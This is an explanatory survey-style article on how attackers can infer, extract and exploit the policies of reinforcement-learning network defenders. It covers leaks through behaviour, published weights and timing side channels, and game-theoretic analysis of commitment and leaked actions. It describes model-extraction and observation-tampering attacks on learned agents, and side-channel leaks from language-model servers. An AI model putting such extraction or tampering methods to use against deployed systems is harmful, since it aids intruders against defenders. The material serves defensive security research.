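# How attackers infer and exploit the policies of reinforcement learning defenders, and how those policies can be protected

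## Learned defenders and what an attacker can find out about them

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. Since at least 2018, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that defend computer networks. These programs watch for signs of intrusion and respond without waiting for a person, for instance by disconnecting a machine from the network or reinstalling it from a clean image. A program's policy is the rule it learns in training, which gives the probability of each action in each situation.

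Attackers also want to know that rule, because an intruder who can predict the defender's response can plan around it. Such an attack has three stages. Information about the policy leaks, the attacker uses it to build a working copy, and the attacker then trains an attack against the copy to defeat the original.

### A running example

In an example network of four computers, called hosts, the defender chooses one action at each step. It can monitor, which changes nothing; restore one host to a clean state, which interrupts anyone using it; or isolate one host, which cuts its links to the others. This gives the defender nine possible actions.

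The state is the complete condition of the network at a given moment, including which hosts the attacker controls. The observation is what the defender sees of the state, here one alert bit per host. The reward is the score for the step. The policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of action a after observation o. If the alert bits read 0100, the policy might restore host 2 with probability 0.7, isolate it with probability 0.2 and continue monitoring with probability 0.1. The defender then picks one of these actions at random according to those probabilities.

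Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 25 specialists, give some typical rewards: −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring one, +0.1 for not intervening. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where r is the reward at each later step and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

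Anyone who knows the rewards can work out a good deal about how the trained defender will behave without watching it act. For example, assume that an alert is genuine with probability p, that an intruder left alone would stay for k steps, and that the defender receives the −2 at each of those steps. Ignoring the discount, restoring the host lowers the reward by 1.1 compared with doing nothing (the penalty of 1 and the forgone 0.1) but avoids an average loss of 2pk, so it is the better choice whenever p is above 0.55/k. With k = 10, a well-trained defender should restore on any alert with more than a 5.5% chance of being real, which means it will react to weak evidence.

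A policy for four hosts is small enough to write out as a table. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, used a computer network of 32 nodes and 48 links, with 68 possible actions. The state has one bit for each node and link, which allows about 10²⁴ states. With that many states, a neural network has to compute the policy, which is stored in the neural network's learned parameters, or weights.

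### What each side can see

The defender in that early work knew the true state of the network, apart from the one compromise in ten that its detection system missed. Defenders in later set-ups see less. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender receives delayed and partial evidence from host alerts and network telemetry, and is never told the attacker's location or plans. How much the defender sees also depends on the attacker. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), monitoring has a 95% chance of detecting an ordinary exploit and a 10% chance of detecting a stealthy version. Ordinary users can also trigger false alarms, as the simulated ones do in *Beyond CAGE* (2022). The bits 0100 may therefore mean an intruder on host 2, or a harmless user on host 2 and an undetected intruder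 on host 3. This uncertainty about the network's true state is called partial observability.

The attacker's view is also limited, but in different ways. In the set-up of Potteiger and colleagues, the intruder begins with the files, processes and system information of a single host and has to scan for the rest. Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, let their attacker map 34 or 51 of 100 nodes and gave it no access to the defender's model. When the defender restores a host, the intruder on it learns only that they have lost their foothold. They can't see the alert bits behind the decision, so they can't tell whether their own exploit triggered the alert, someone else's software did, or the policy happened to draw one of its rarer actions.

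Those random draws can strongly affect a defender's score. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran a published defender called KEEP on the same simulated episodes with fresh random draws for its actions. They attribute 88.9% of the variance in episode scores (interval 71.6% to 99.8%) to those draws and the events that followed from them. A policy's score in one episode is therefore a poor guide to its score in the next, even on the same network.

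They also found that the simulator silently discards any action sent to an agent that is still busy with its previous one. KEEP checks for this before it acts. A defender without this check would make some choices that leave no trace on the network, so an outside observer could not recover them.

### The simulators, and what lies beyond them

Defenders are trained in simulators, because few operators would let a half-trained one make mistakes on a working network. The most used simulator is CybORG, an open-source program that underlies a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the first two challenges as set on a small enterprise network and the third on a network of drones. The second, CAGE 2, has thirteen machines in three subnets. The attacker starts on a user's machine and tries to disrupt a critical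 server. The defender can monitor the network, analyse or restore a host, remove malicious processes, or plant decoy services. CAGE 2 comes with two scripted attackers, BLine, which has full information about the network from the start, and Meander, which has to explore it subnet by subnet. The best possible score is 0, for an episode with no footholds and no restores.

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, puts a team of defenders on a larger enterprise network for 500 steps. It has become the common benchmark for learned defenders, with KEEP and another defender, H-MARL Expert, as reference points. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes CyberWheel, a separate simulator that builds a network of hosts, subnets and routers from a configuration file. CyberWheel's attack actions follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue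 of techniques that real intruders use.

*TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers evaluate defenders in these simulators almost exclusively against fixed, hand-written attackers. Hicks and colleagues expect defenders trained against simplistic or predictable opponents to be brittle. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) acknowledges another limitation in its own experiments, where attackers wait their turn to act, as real adversaries do not.

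As far as the research literature shows, learned defenders have not reached production. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. The automated responses that companies run are playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. Potteiger and colleagues open their paper by calling learned defenders "increasingly adopted" on enterprise networks, but they give no example there, and their own defenders run in CybORG. Rice and colleagues' statement deserves more weight because it is more specific, though it cannot rule out a vendor that runs such a system and publishes nothing about it.

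The studies closest to real deployment use real software in artificial conditions. CybORG has a companion emulator on Amazon's cloud, according to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes a defender that was trained in a simulator and then moved to a test network of virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) skips the simulator and trains in an "operational network", which it defines as an emulated network without real users or real attackers. Defence ministries fund much of this work and describe it as research. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes its work as part of a programme to demonstrate concepts for "generation-after-next" military platforms, and DARPA's *Cyber Agents for Security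 Testing and Learning Environments* aims to explore reinforcement learning on realistic test networks.

### Three routes to a policy

Attackers can get at a policy through the computer that runs it, through what it does, or through the files that contain it.

The time a computer takes to evaluate a policy, the power it draws and the messages it sends can all vary with what it is computing. These by-products are called side channels. The clearest recent examples come from outside network defence. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes language-model servers that work faster by drafting several tokens (pieces of words) at once and then checking them. The sizes of the network packets reveal how many drafted tokens passed the check, which is enough to identify a user's query with over 90% accuracy. *Secure Goal-Oriented Communication* (2025) analyses an eavesdropper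 who infers the state of a controlled system from the timing of messages alone. Encrypting the content does not prevent either leak. The attacker does need some form of access, such as sharing the same hardware or being able to observe the traffic.

An intruder needs only a foothold on the network, which it wants anyway, to observe the defender's visible behaviour. The defender cannot prevent this completely, because an action such as a restore must affect the intruder to be useful as a defence. A designer can make the behaviour harder to interpret, but the defender will then perform somewhat worse.

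Attackers can steal a defender's files, or download them if their owners have published them. The winners of the first CAGE challenge released their source code, training set-up and trained models, as they report in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The code and trained weights for KEEP and H-MARL Expert have also been released. Publishing these files helps research, and the audit by Rice and colleagues would have been impossible without it. But a company that adapted a public defender for its own network would start with much of its policy already public.

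### How much the attacker knows

Published attacks assume very different amounts of knowledge, and a result for an attacker who has the policy's weights may have little relevance to one who knows only that it has lost a few footholds. It helps to order the possibilities by how much the attacker knows.

| What the attacker has | What supplies it | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | General knowledge of network defence | Any evidence about this defender |
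| Visible effects | Behaviour on hosts the attacker holds | The observations behind each action |
| State and action pairs | Behaviour, plus a tapped sensor feed or a side channel that reveals the inputs | Situations that never came up |
| The training algorithm and reward | Published papers and code, or stolen ones | The accidents of the particular training run |
| A runnable copy | Theft or publication of the packaged program | The exact probabilities and the internal workings |
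| The weights | Theft or publication of the model files | The random draws still to come |

Some attackers fall between two rungs. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studies an attacker who eavesdrops on the actions and rewards but cannot interact with the target's environment, and who compensates by training stand-in models on related tasks. The third rung is the usual assumption in work on policy extraction, which means copying a policy without access to its parameters. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), the attacker sees states and actions but not the neural network's structure, its weights, the training algorithm or any confidence scores. This is already a strong assumption for a network defender, because the intruder would need to see the defender's alerts as well as its responses.

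Even a long record of pairs has limits. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*, ask for a copy that is close to the original everywhere,

$$\max_{s \in S} \|\pi_{\hat\theta}(s) - \pi_{\theta^*}(s)\|_2 \le \psi$$

where θ* stands for the true weights, θ̂ for the attacker's estimate and ψ for the largest error the attacker will accept in any state s. Recorded pairs cannot guarantee this, because they say nothing definite about states that the system never visited. Their attacker therefore also needs an approximate version of the objective that the designers trained for. Training tends to stop at a peak of that objective, so the attacker can list the peaks in advance and use the recorded behaviour to decide among them. (The paper calls this prior knowledge "side-channel information", a looser use of the term than the usual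 one.) It is the jumpy-defender calculation on a larger scale.

Knowing how a defender was trained does not give an attacker its policy, though. Rice and colleagues repaired KEEP's published training code and ran it from three random starting points. The resulting defenders scored between −316.72 and −189.97, while the released one scored −191.34. Even the run that matched the released score may choose different actions in the same situations.

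The last two rungs, a runnable copy and the weights, look almost the same but differ in how much work the attacker must do. With a runnable copy, the attacker can present the alert bits 0100 repeatedly and count the responses. Estimating a probability of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,100 draws for that one observation. With the weights, the attacker can get the same number in a single calculation, and can also compute how each input bit affects the decision, which sampling reveals only slowly. A file of weights may still need some work before it runs. To rebuild the two reference defenders, Rice and colleagues had to supply software versions that the published repositories do not declare.

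### How much of the attack anyone has carried out

Researchers have built the stages of the attack, mostly one at a time and on different targets. Sajid and colleagues extract controllers for physical systems. Masukawa and colleagues start at a later stage, with working defenders on isolated servers, and train attackers that do great damage to them in simulation. Those attackers learn only from what an intruder could observe, but they can replay the encounter as often as they like. Inference also works in the opposite direction. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026), a defender in CAGE 2 learns to infer the attacker's actions from its own observations, after training on 10,000 recorded steps for each of two attackers. Extraction is the least studied part of this literature, and the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement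 Learning* (2025) still describes such attacks on deep reinforcement learning as limited in number.

The closest thing to an attack that both infers a policy and exploits it is in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), which used a toy problem, balancing a pole on a cart. Behzadan and Hsu recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of programs doing this task, trained an imitation on the recordings, and used the imitation's estimates of which actions are worst to train an adversary. The adversary then tampered with what the original programs observed. About six to eleven false readings per episode lowered the targets' scores by between 478 and 491 points on average, in a task whose episodes last 500 steps. The attacker had a replica of the environment, a perfect view of every state and reward, and the power to falsify the target's inputs, which are advantages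 few network intruders have.

No public study appears to have tested a full attack on a learned defender in live use, in which the attacker copies the defender's policy from leaked information and then uses the copy to beat it. If Rice and colleagues are right that no learned defender is in production, such a test has not yet been possible.

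## What knowledge of the defender's policy is worth to an attacker

A stolen or copied policy helps an attacker only if it leads them to act differently. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, can measure how much the attacker gains by doing so. With some policies, the defender loses nothing when an attacker learns the policy but can lose a great deal when the attacker sees a single action.

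### The defender as part of the environment

While both sides keep adapting, an intruder has to plan against a defender whose policy is also changing. A frozen defender's policy no longer changes, so its reactions become a regular part of the network's behavior, and the intruder can plan around them as they would around a nightly reboot.

In the four-host network, suppose that the state is s, the intruder takes action b, and the defender sees the alert pattern o and takes action a. The chance that the network moves to state s′ is

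$$P_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{o} O(o \mid s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid o)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where O gives the chance of each alert pattern and P describes how the network responds to the two actions together. The sums run over everything the defender might see and do, so the result depends only on the state and the intruder's own action. A problem of this form is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-player problem that reinforcement learning solves. If an exploit on host 2 always produces the alert bits 0100, for example, the intruder has a 10% chance of a usable foothold after that step, and can compare this with a slower route that raises fewer alerts.

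*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for attackers who tamper with a reinforcement learning agent. The attacker can alter the state or the agent's observation, action or reward, within limits that keep the changes stealthy. The paper treats these as four separate moves within each time step and enlarges the state to record what has happened so far in the step. An optimal policy for this enlarged problem is an optimal attack. Standard methods can find one because the size of the enlarged problem grows only polynomially with the size of the original environment and policy.

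An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can do this calculation without touching the target. An attacker who knows neither can still learn the attack, but only by interacting with the target over many episodes. On a live network, each episode is an intrusion that someone may notice, so knowing the policy lets the attacker practise without that risk.

The theorem assumes an attacker who sees everything that passes between the agent and its environment. An intruder who can't see the alert bits still faces a single-player problem, but it is partially observable and so much harder to solve exactly. If the defender remembers earlier alerts, the state must also include that memory. The reduction fails if the defender retrains during the attack, because retraining changes the probabilities.

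### Best response and exploitability

A counter-policy is an attacker's policy built to do well against one particular defender, and a best response is a counter-policy that does as well as any can. Let v(π, μ) be the defender's expected result when the defender follows π and the attacker follows μ. Assume for now that the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The definitions in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, then come to

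$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\mu} v(\pi, \mu), \qquad v^* = \max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} v(\pi,\mu), \qquad \delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

Here b(π) is the attacker's best response to π, and v* is the value of the game, the best result a defender can guarantee against every attacker. The exploitability δ(π) is the gap between v* and the defender's result when it plays π against b(π).

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) includes a game small enough to work out by hand. The defender has two guards for four targets, and the attacker hits one. The defender's payoffs are as follows, and the attacker's are the opposite.

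| Target attacked | Result if guarded | Result if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | +1 | −2 |
| 3 or 4 | +2 | −1 |

If target 1 has a guard with probability x, an attack there gives the defender x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2 on average. If target 3 has a guard with probability x, an attack there gives 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1. Coverage of 2/3 for targets 1 and 2 and 1/3 for targets 3 and 4 makes the average 0 for every target and uses both guards fully. The defender would need more than two guards to raise all four averages above 0, so the value of the game is 0.

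A defender that always guards targets 1 and 2 loses 1 to an attack on target 3, so its exploitability is 1. A defender that picks two targets at random, with every pair equally likely, covers each target half the time. It loses 1/2 on average to an attack on target 1, so its exploitability is 1/2. The defender with the 2/3 and 1/3 coverage has an exploitability of 0, so it could publish its probabilities without losing anything.

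Exploitability also limits how much a capable attacker can gain from knowing the policy. Even without knowing it, such an attacker can play the strategy that holds every defender to v* or less, so learning the policy improves their result by at most δ(π). An attacker who would otherwise play badly may gain more.

A poker experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows how large the gain can be. They trained a program with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, on 100,000 episodes of Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. A strong opponent that had not prepared for this program won 0.72 per game from it. A best response would have won about 2.39 per game, averaged over the two seats (half of the reported total of 4.78). Knowledge of the policy was worth the difference, about 1.67 per game, which is more than twice what the unprepared opponent won through general skill. The trained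 program was slightly more exploitable than one that played at random, whose total was 4.74. A2C is not known for producing players that are hard to exploit, so these results may not apply to policies trained by other methods.

Exploitability does not account for how hard a winning strategy is to find. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to only one brilliant line of play. It is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Exploitability is also impossible to calculate exactly for large games, because the calculation must go through every decision point, and no-limit poker has about 10¹⁶⁰ of them. For such games, researchers train an attacker and treat its success as a lower bound on exploitability.

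### Two secrets

An attacker who knows a stochastic policy still doesn't know what the defender will do next, because the defender draws each action from a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. An intruder who has the policy's weights can work out how likely the defender is to restore a host, but not whether it will do so this time. If the policy is deterministic, anyone who knows it and the defender's observation also knows the action.

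In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses a game that is not zero-sum to show that the two secrets have separate values. The leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell gives the leader's result, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays Up, which is better whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down and show this to the follower, the follower plays Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to choose at random, with Down slightly more likely than Up. The follower still prefers Right, and the leader's average approaches 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 as the two probabilities get closer. This works only if the follower sees the probabilities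 but not the move chosen. A follower who saw the move would answer every Up with Left, and the leader could not get more than 2.

An attacker can also learn part of the draw, for instance some of the random bits that the defender uses to choose. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) analyses this for repeated matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. A player with h secret random bits per round can guarantee an average payoff of h/2. When a fraction α of the bits leaks, the guarantee shrinks by the same fraction, even if the player doesn't know which bits have leaked.

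### When a defender can let its policy be known

In the Stackelberg model, the defender commits to a mixed strategy. The attacker observes the strategy, but not the action drawn from it, and then responds. Security researchers have used this model to schedule police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights, where an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. The model applies equally well when the attacker learns the policy from a leak.

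For zero-sum games, the effect of being observed follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu} v(\pi,\mu) = \min_{\mu}\max_{\pi} v(\pi,\mu)$$

The defender commits and the attacker responds on the left side, and the order is reversed on the right. The two values are equal as long as both players may use mixed strategies, so going first does not put the defender at a disadvantage. Conitzer concludes that the best strategies to commit to in such a game are also the best to play in secret.

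This guarantee applies to a defender that chose its policy expecting to be observed. Training against one or two scripted intruders doesn't generally produce such a policy, and if the weights leak, an attacker's best response can lower the defender's payoff by the policy's full exploitability.

Network defence is usually not zero-sum either. Under the typical rewards that Hicks and colleagues list, the defender loses 1 point for restoring a host, but the intruder doesn't gain that point. In such games openness can be an advantage, as it was for the leader who got 2.5 instead of 1. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) gives the general rule that the ability to commit "sometimes helps, and never hurts". The rule compares the best possible commitment with an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing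 its own strategy alone.

In practice, a defender often can't tell whether an attacker has observed its policy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, find that this frequently doesn't matter. They study games in which guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, though not necessarily equally. If the attacker hits only one target, and a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, then every optimal commitment is also an equilibrium strategy for the simultaneous game. The defender can then use the same strategy whether or not the attacker has observed it.

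They also give a game that breaks the second condition, in which a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target attacked | Defender's result (guarded / unguarded) | Attacker's result (guarded / unguarded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Let p be the probability that the guard covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker expects 5 − 3p from target 1 and 4 − p from target 2, so it prefers target 1 until p reaches 1/2. If the attacker can see the defender's strategy, the defender sets p = 1/2. The two targets are then equally good for the attacker, and the usual convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour, so the attacker hits target 1 and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the strategy, the defender has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, which are never worth attacking. The attacker therefore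 expects p = 1 and hits target 2, and the defender gets −2, which is 11.5 less than when its strategy is visible.

Korzhyk and colleagues account for uncertainty about whether the attacker observes the defender's mixed strategy by assigning a probability to that observation. At probability 1 this gives the Stackelberg model, and at 0 the simultaneous game. At probabilities in between, the best strategy may differ from the best strategy in either model, but a strategy that is optimal in both remains an equilibrium choice throughout. In the game above, a defender who moves from p = 1/2 to p = 1 gains 0.5 against an attacker who has not observed the strategy and loses 11.5 against one who has. The defender should therefore stay at 1/2 whenever the probability of being observed is above 1/24, or about 4%.

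The optimal commitment rarely fails to be an equilibrium strategy when the attacker hits one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each of many settings, and it failed in fewer than 6% of these games. Failures became common with two or three simultaneous attacks. A visible guard can deter an attack on a target that the defender cannot protect well, but the guard is wasted there if the attacker hasn't seen it. The case of simultaneous attacks matters for networks, where an intruder can go after several hosts at once.

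Attackers may also see too little to estimate the mixed strategy accurately. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves that in games that are not zero-sum, an optimal commitment that is mixed is not robust to this uncertainty. Conitzer's game with Up and Down shows why. Suppose the leader plays each half the time and the follower responds to whichever they have seen more often in an odd number of rounds. Half of all followers will see more Ups and play Left, so the leader averages 1.5 instead of 2.5. If the leader plays Down 60% of the time, it gets 2.4 instead of 2.5 against a fully informed follower but averages about 2.1 against one who has watched 25 rounds. The paper also constructs robust commitments that still come close to the Stackelberg result. This problem doesn't arise in zero-sum games, where an attacker's mistakes cannot hurt the defender.

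An attacker may also be unable to tell some actions apart. An intruder might notice a restore but see no difference between monitoring and planting a decoy on a distant host. In an example game from *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, the defender's utility is 2 without commitment, 3.5 when the attacker can distinguish only two groups of actions, and 6.5 when the attacker can distinguish them all. Utility is lower with two groups because the attacker assumes the defender will secretly pick whichever action in each group suits it best. A defender with frozen, published weights could avoid that suspicion if the attacker believes those weights are in use.

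Finding the best policy for a defender to commit to is harder than attacking a fixed policy. McMahan and colleagues model the defender's side of their tampering problem as a Stackelberg game played over time. They show that even approximating the solution is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

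### When the realised action leaks

The minimax guarantee depends on keeping the draw secret. Suppose that, in the earlier game with four targets and two guards, the attacker can check whether target 1 has a guard before choosing where to strike. Xu and colleagues compare three defender strategies for this case, all of which the attacker knows in advance.

The defender can use fixed pairs, guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3. This gives the ideal coverage and a result of 0 without a leak. But an attacker who sees a guard on target 1 now knows that targets 3 and 4 have none, and takes 1 from the defender. An attacker who sees no guard on target 1 hits it and takes 2. The average is

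$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{4}{3}$$

The defender can instead spread the same coverage over all six pairs, using {1, 2} with probability 10/27, {3, 4} with probability 1/27, and each of the other four pairs with probability 4/27. Target 1 still has a guard in 18 cases out of 27. In those cases target 2 has the other guard with probability 10/18 = 5/9, and targets 3 and 4 each have it with probability 4/18 = 2/9. An attack on target 2 then gives the defender 5/9 − 2 × 4/9 = −1/3, and an attack on target 3 or 4 gives 2 × 2/9 − 7/9 = −1/3. The average becomes

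$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{8}{9}$$

Finally, the defender can keep one guard on target 1 at all times and place the other on target 2 with probability 5/9 and on targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The attacker then learns nothing from the check, and the best remaining attack gives the defender a payoff of −1/3.

| Strategy | Coverage of targets 1, 2, 3, 4 | No leak | Target 1 observed |
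|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| Spread over all pairs | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | −8/9 |
| Target 1 always guarded | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Fixed pairs and spread pairs cover every target equally often, and an attacker who sees no draw can't exploit either. They lose different amounts under the leak because they differ in how much one guard's position reveals about the other's. Exploitability as defined above doesn't measure this difference, so a score of 0 is little evidence of safety once actions become visible.

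No defender strategy can do better than −1/3 against this leak. The attacker sees when target 1 is empty and gains 2, and when it is guarded, the one remaining guard can't hold the loss on the other three targets below 1/3. The defender therefore does best by always guarding target 1, which means changing the coverage itself. This change leaves the defender worse off if there is no leak. If the leak occurs with probability q, the defender loses 8q/9 on average by spreading the pairs and 1/3 by always guarding target 1, so always guarding it is better only when q is above 3/8.

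Some correlation is unavoidable. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a defender uses all its guards, seeing whether any one target has a guard always reduces uncertainty about the rest, unless that target's status was already certain. In the paper's example, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and choose among three daily plans. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always name an area that will be empty in the afternoon. The defender of the four-host network has a simple form of the same problem. It takes one action per step, so an intruder who sees host 2 restored knows that no other host was restored or isolated in that step.

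### Why the best strategy under a leak is hard to compute

Without a leak, the best coverage is the solution of a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear limits and which computers solve quickly. It needs one variable per target. A leak from target i brings in pairs, because the attacker's choice depends on how likely target j is to have a guard when target i has one. The linear program of Xu, Jiang and colleagues therefore uses the probability x_ij that targets i and j both have guards, with x_ii for target i alone. The defender maximises

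$$p_0 u + \sum_{i} p_i (u_i + v_i)$$

where p_i is the probability that target i leaks, p_0 the probability that nothing does, and u the result without a leak. The terms u_i and v_i are the results when the attacker sees target i guarded or unguarded, each weighted by how often that happens. Since the attacker picks the worst target for the defender, u_i has to satisfy

$$u_i \le r_j x_{ij} + c_j (x_{ii} - x_{ij}) \quad \text{for every target } j$$

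with r_j the defender's result at a guarded target and c_j at an unguarded one. Similar limits apply to u and v_i. For the spread pairs with i = 1 and j = 2, the right-hand side is 10/27 − 2 × 8/27 = −2/9, the first term of the sum worked out above.

It is hard to determine which tables of pair probabilities two or more real guards could produce. Listing every arrangement of guards would answer this, but 10 guards on 20 targets already have 184,756 arrangements. Xu, Jiang and colleagues prove that optimising over these tables is NP-hard, so no fast method is known that works in general. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, finding the k points in a network that have the most links among them. Each point becomes a target, and the defender earns a reward of 1 for each link with both ends guarded. The best table of pair probabilities then corresponds to placing k guards on the most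 densely linked group, so a fast method for finding that table would also solve the network problem. The subproblem that standard solvers for security games repeat at every round is NP-hard for the same reason.

The problem is hard in general, but some cases can still be solved. If only a few targets can leak, the time needed to solve the subproblem grows exponentially with the number of those targets but only polynomially with everything else. In simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, the exact method took about three minutes per game and lost roughly half as much to the leak as the traditional method, which ignores leaks. When any target could leak, choosing the most random strategy with the same coverage did almost as well in a few seconds.

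The exact solution also requires the defender to know which targets leak and how often, which Xu, Dughmi and colleagues consider unrealistic. In their experiments, a defender that optimised for the wrong leak could do worse than one that ignored leaks. An attacker can exploit this by spreading false hints about which targets they can see, so that the defender moves guards to those targets and away from the real objective.

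## What the computer running the policy leaks, and how to stop it

A mixed strategy protects the defender only while the attacker can't see which action the defender has drawn. A computer makes that draw, so an attacker who can read the computer's side channels may learn the action before it affects the network, or learn something about the policy behind it.

Researchers have mostly studied these leaks on image classifiers and language models. A learned defender usually uses a much smaller neural network. The same mechanisms apply to it, but the accuracies may differ from those reported.

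### Measuring a leak

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let A be the defender's action and T what the attacker measures, such as a response time. Then

$$I(A;T) = H(A) - H(A \mid T), \qquad H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

where H(A) is the attacker's uncertainty about the action beforehand, in bits, and H(A | T) is the average uncertainty that remains after the measurement.

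Suppose that the defender in the four-host network is equally likely to restore host 2 or to keep monitoring. The attacker's uncertainty is 1 bit. If the response time lets the attacker guess correctly 80% of the time, whichever action it is, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$$

so each observation leaks about 0.28 bits. If the computer always responds after the same time, the measurement is the same for both actions and the leak is zero.

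The share of correct guesses can hide a leak when one action is rare. Suppose the defender restores the host only 5% of the time and the timing is as informative as before. The attacker's best guess is always "monitor", which is right 95% of the time with or without the timing measurement. But a response time typical of a restore raises the probability of a restore from 5% to about 17%, which may be enough to make an intruder hold back. The leak does show up in the mutual information, which is about 0.06 bits.

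Measurement noise also hides a single action much better than it hides a frozen policy. If the defender restores with probability p, a share 0.2 + 0.6p of its response times will look like restores. At p = 0.7 the share is 0.62, and an attacker who knows the error rate can recover p from it. If the attacker also knows which alert pattern prompted each response, estimating p with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 6,500 observations, roughly three times the 2,100 needed by someone who sees the actions themselves.

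### Run time

A neural network computes its layers one after another, so a deeper network usually takes longer. Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), in *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, used run time to estimate the depth of image classifiers. They timed 100 networks of known depth on a server processor and fitted a statistical model to predict depth from run time. They report that the model predicted the correct depth for all three target networks, which had 9, 11 and 13 layers.

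That result is weaker than it sounds, because the two best models predicted 10.15 and 10.02 layers for the 11-layer network, and Duddu and colleagues rounded every prediction up. Across their wider data, the best model had a mean squared error of 3.77, or a typical error of about two layers. Depth is hard to infer from timing because wide layers also take longer to run. In a sample of their measurements, versions of a 16-layer network took 0.50 to 0.86 seconds, and versions of a 19-layer network took 0.55 to 1.11 seconds.

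The attacker in this experiment needed the same type of processor as the target's and permission to send inputs to the target. The timings came from the local machine's processor clock, which excludes time spent on other programs. A remote attacker would also have to separate the run time from network delays, a problem Duddu and colleagues discuss but did not test.

Knowing the depth narrows the search for a similar network. Duddu and colleagues ran an automated search over 50 designs of the right depth and trained each to reproduce the target's outputs. The best designs came within five percentage points of the targets' accuracy at classifying images. They may not be close copies, though, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

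Depth is also the same for every input, so it doesn't reveal which action a defender has chosen. An ordinary fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before, performs the same number of multiplications whatever the alert bits are. Its run time depends on the input when the software takes shortcuts. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack on networks that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. The time saved depends on the input, and the attackers used it to predict which class the network would choose, the output that corresponds to a defender's action.

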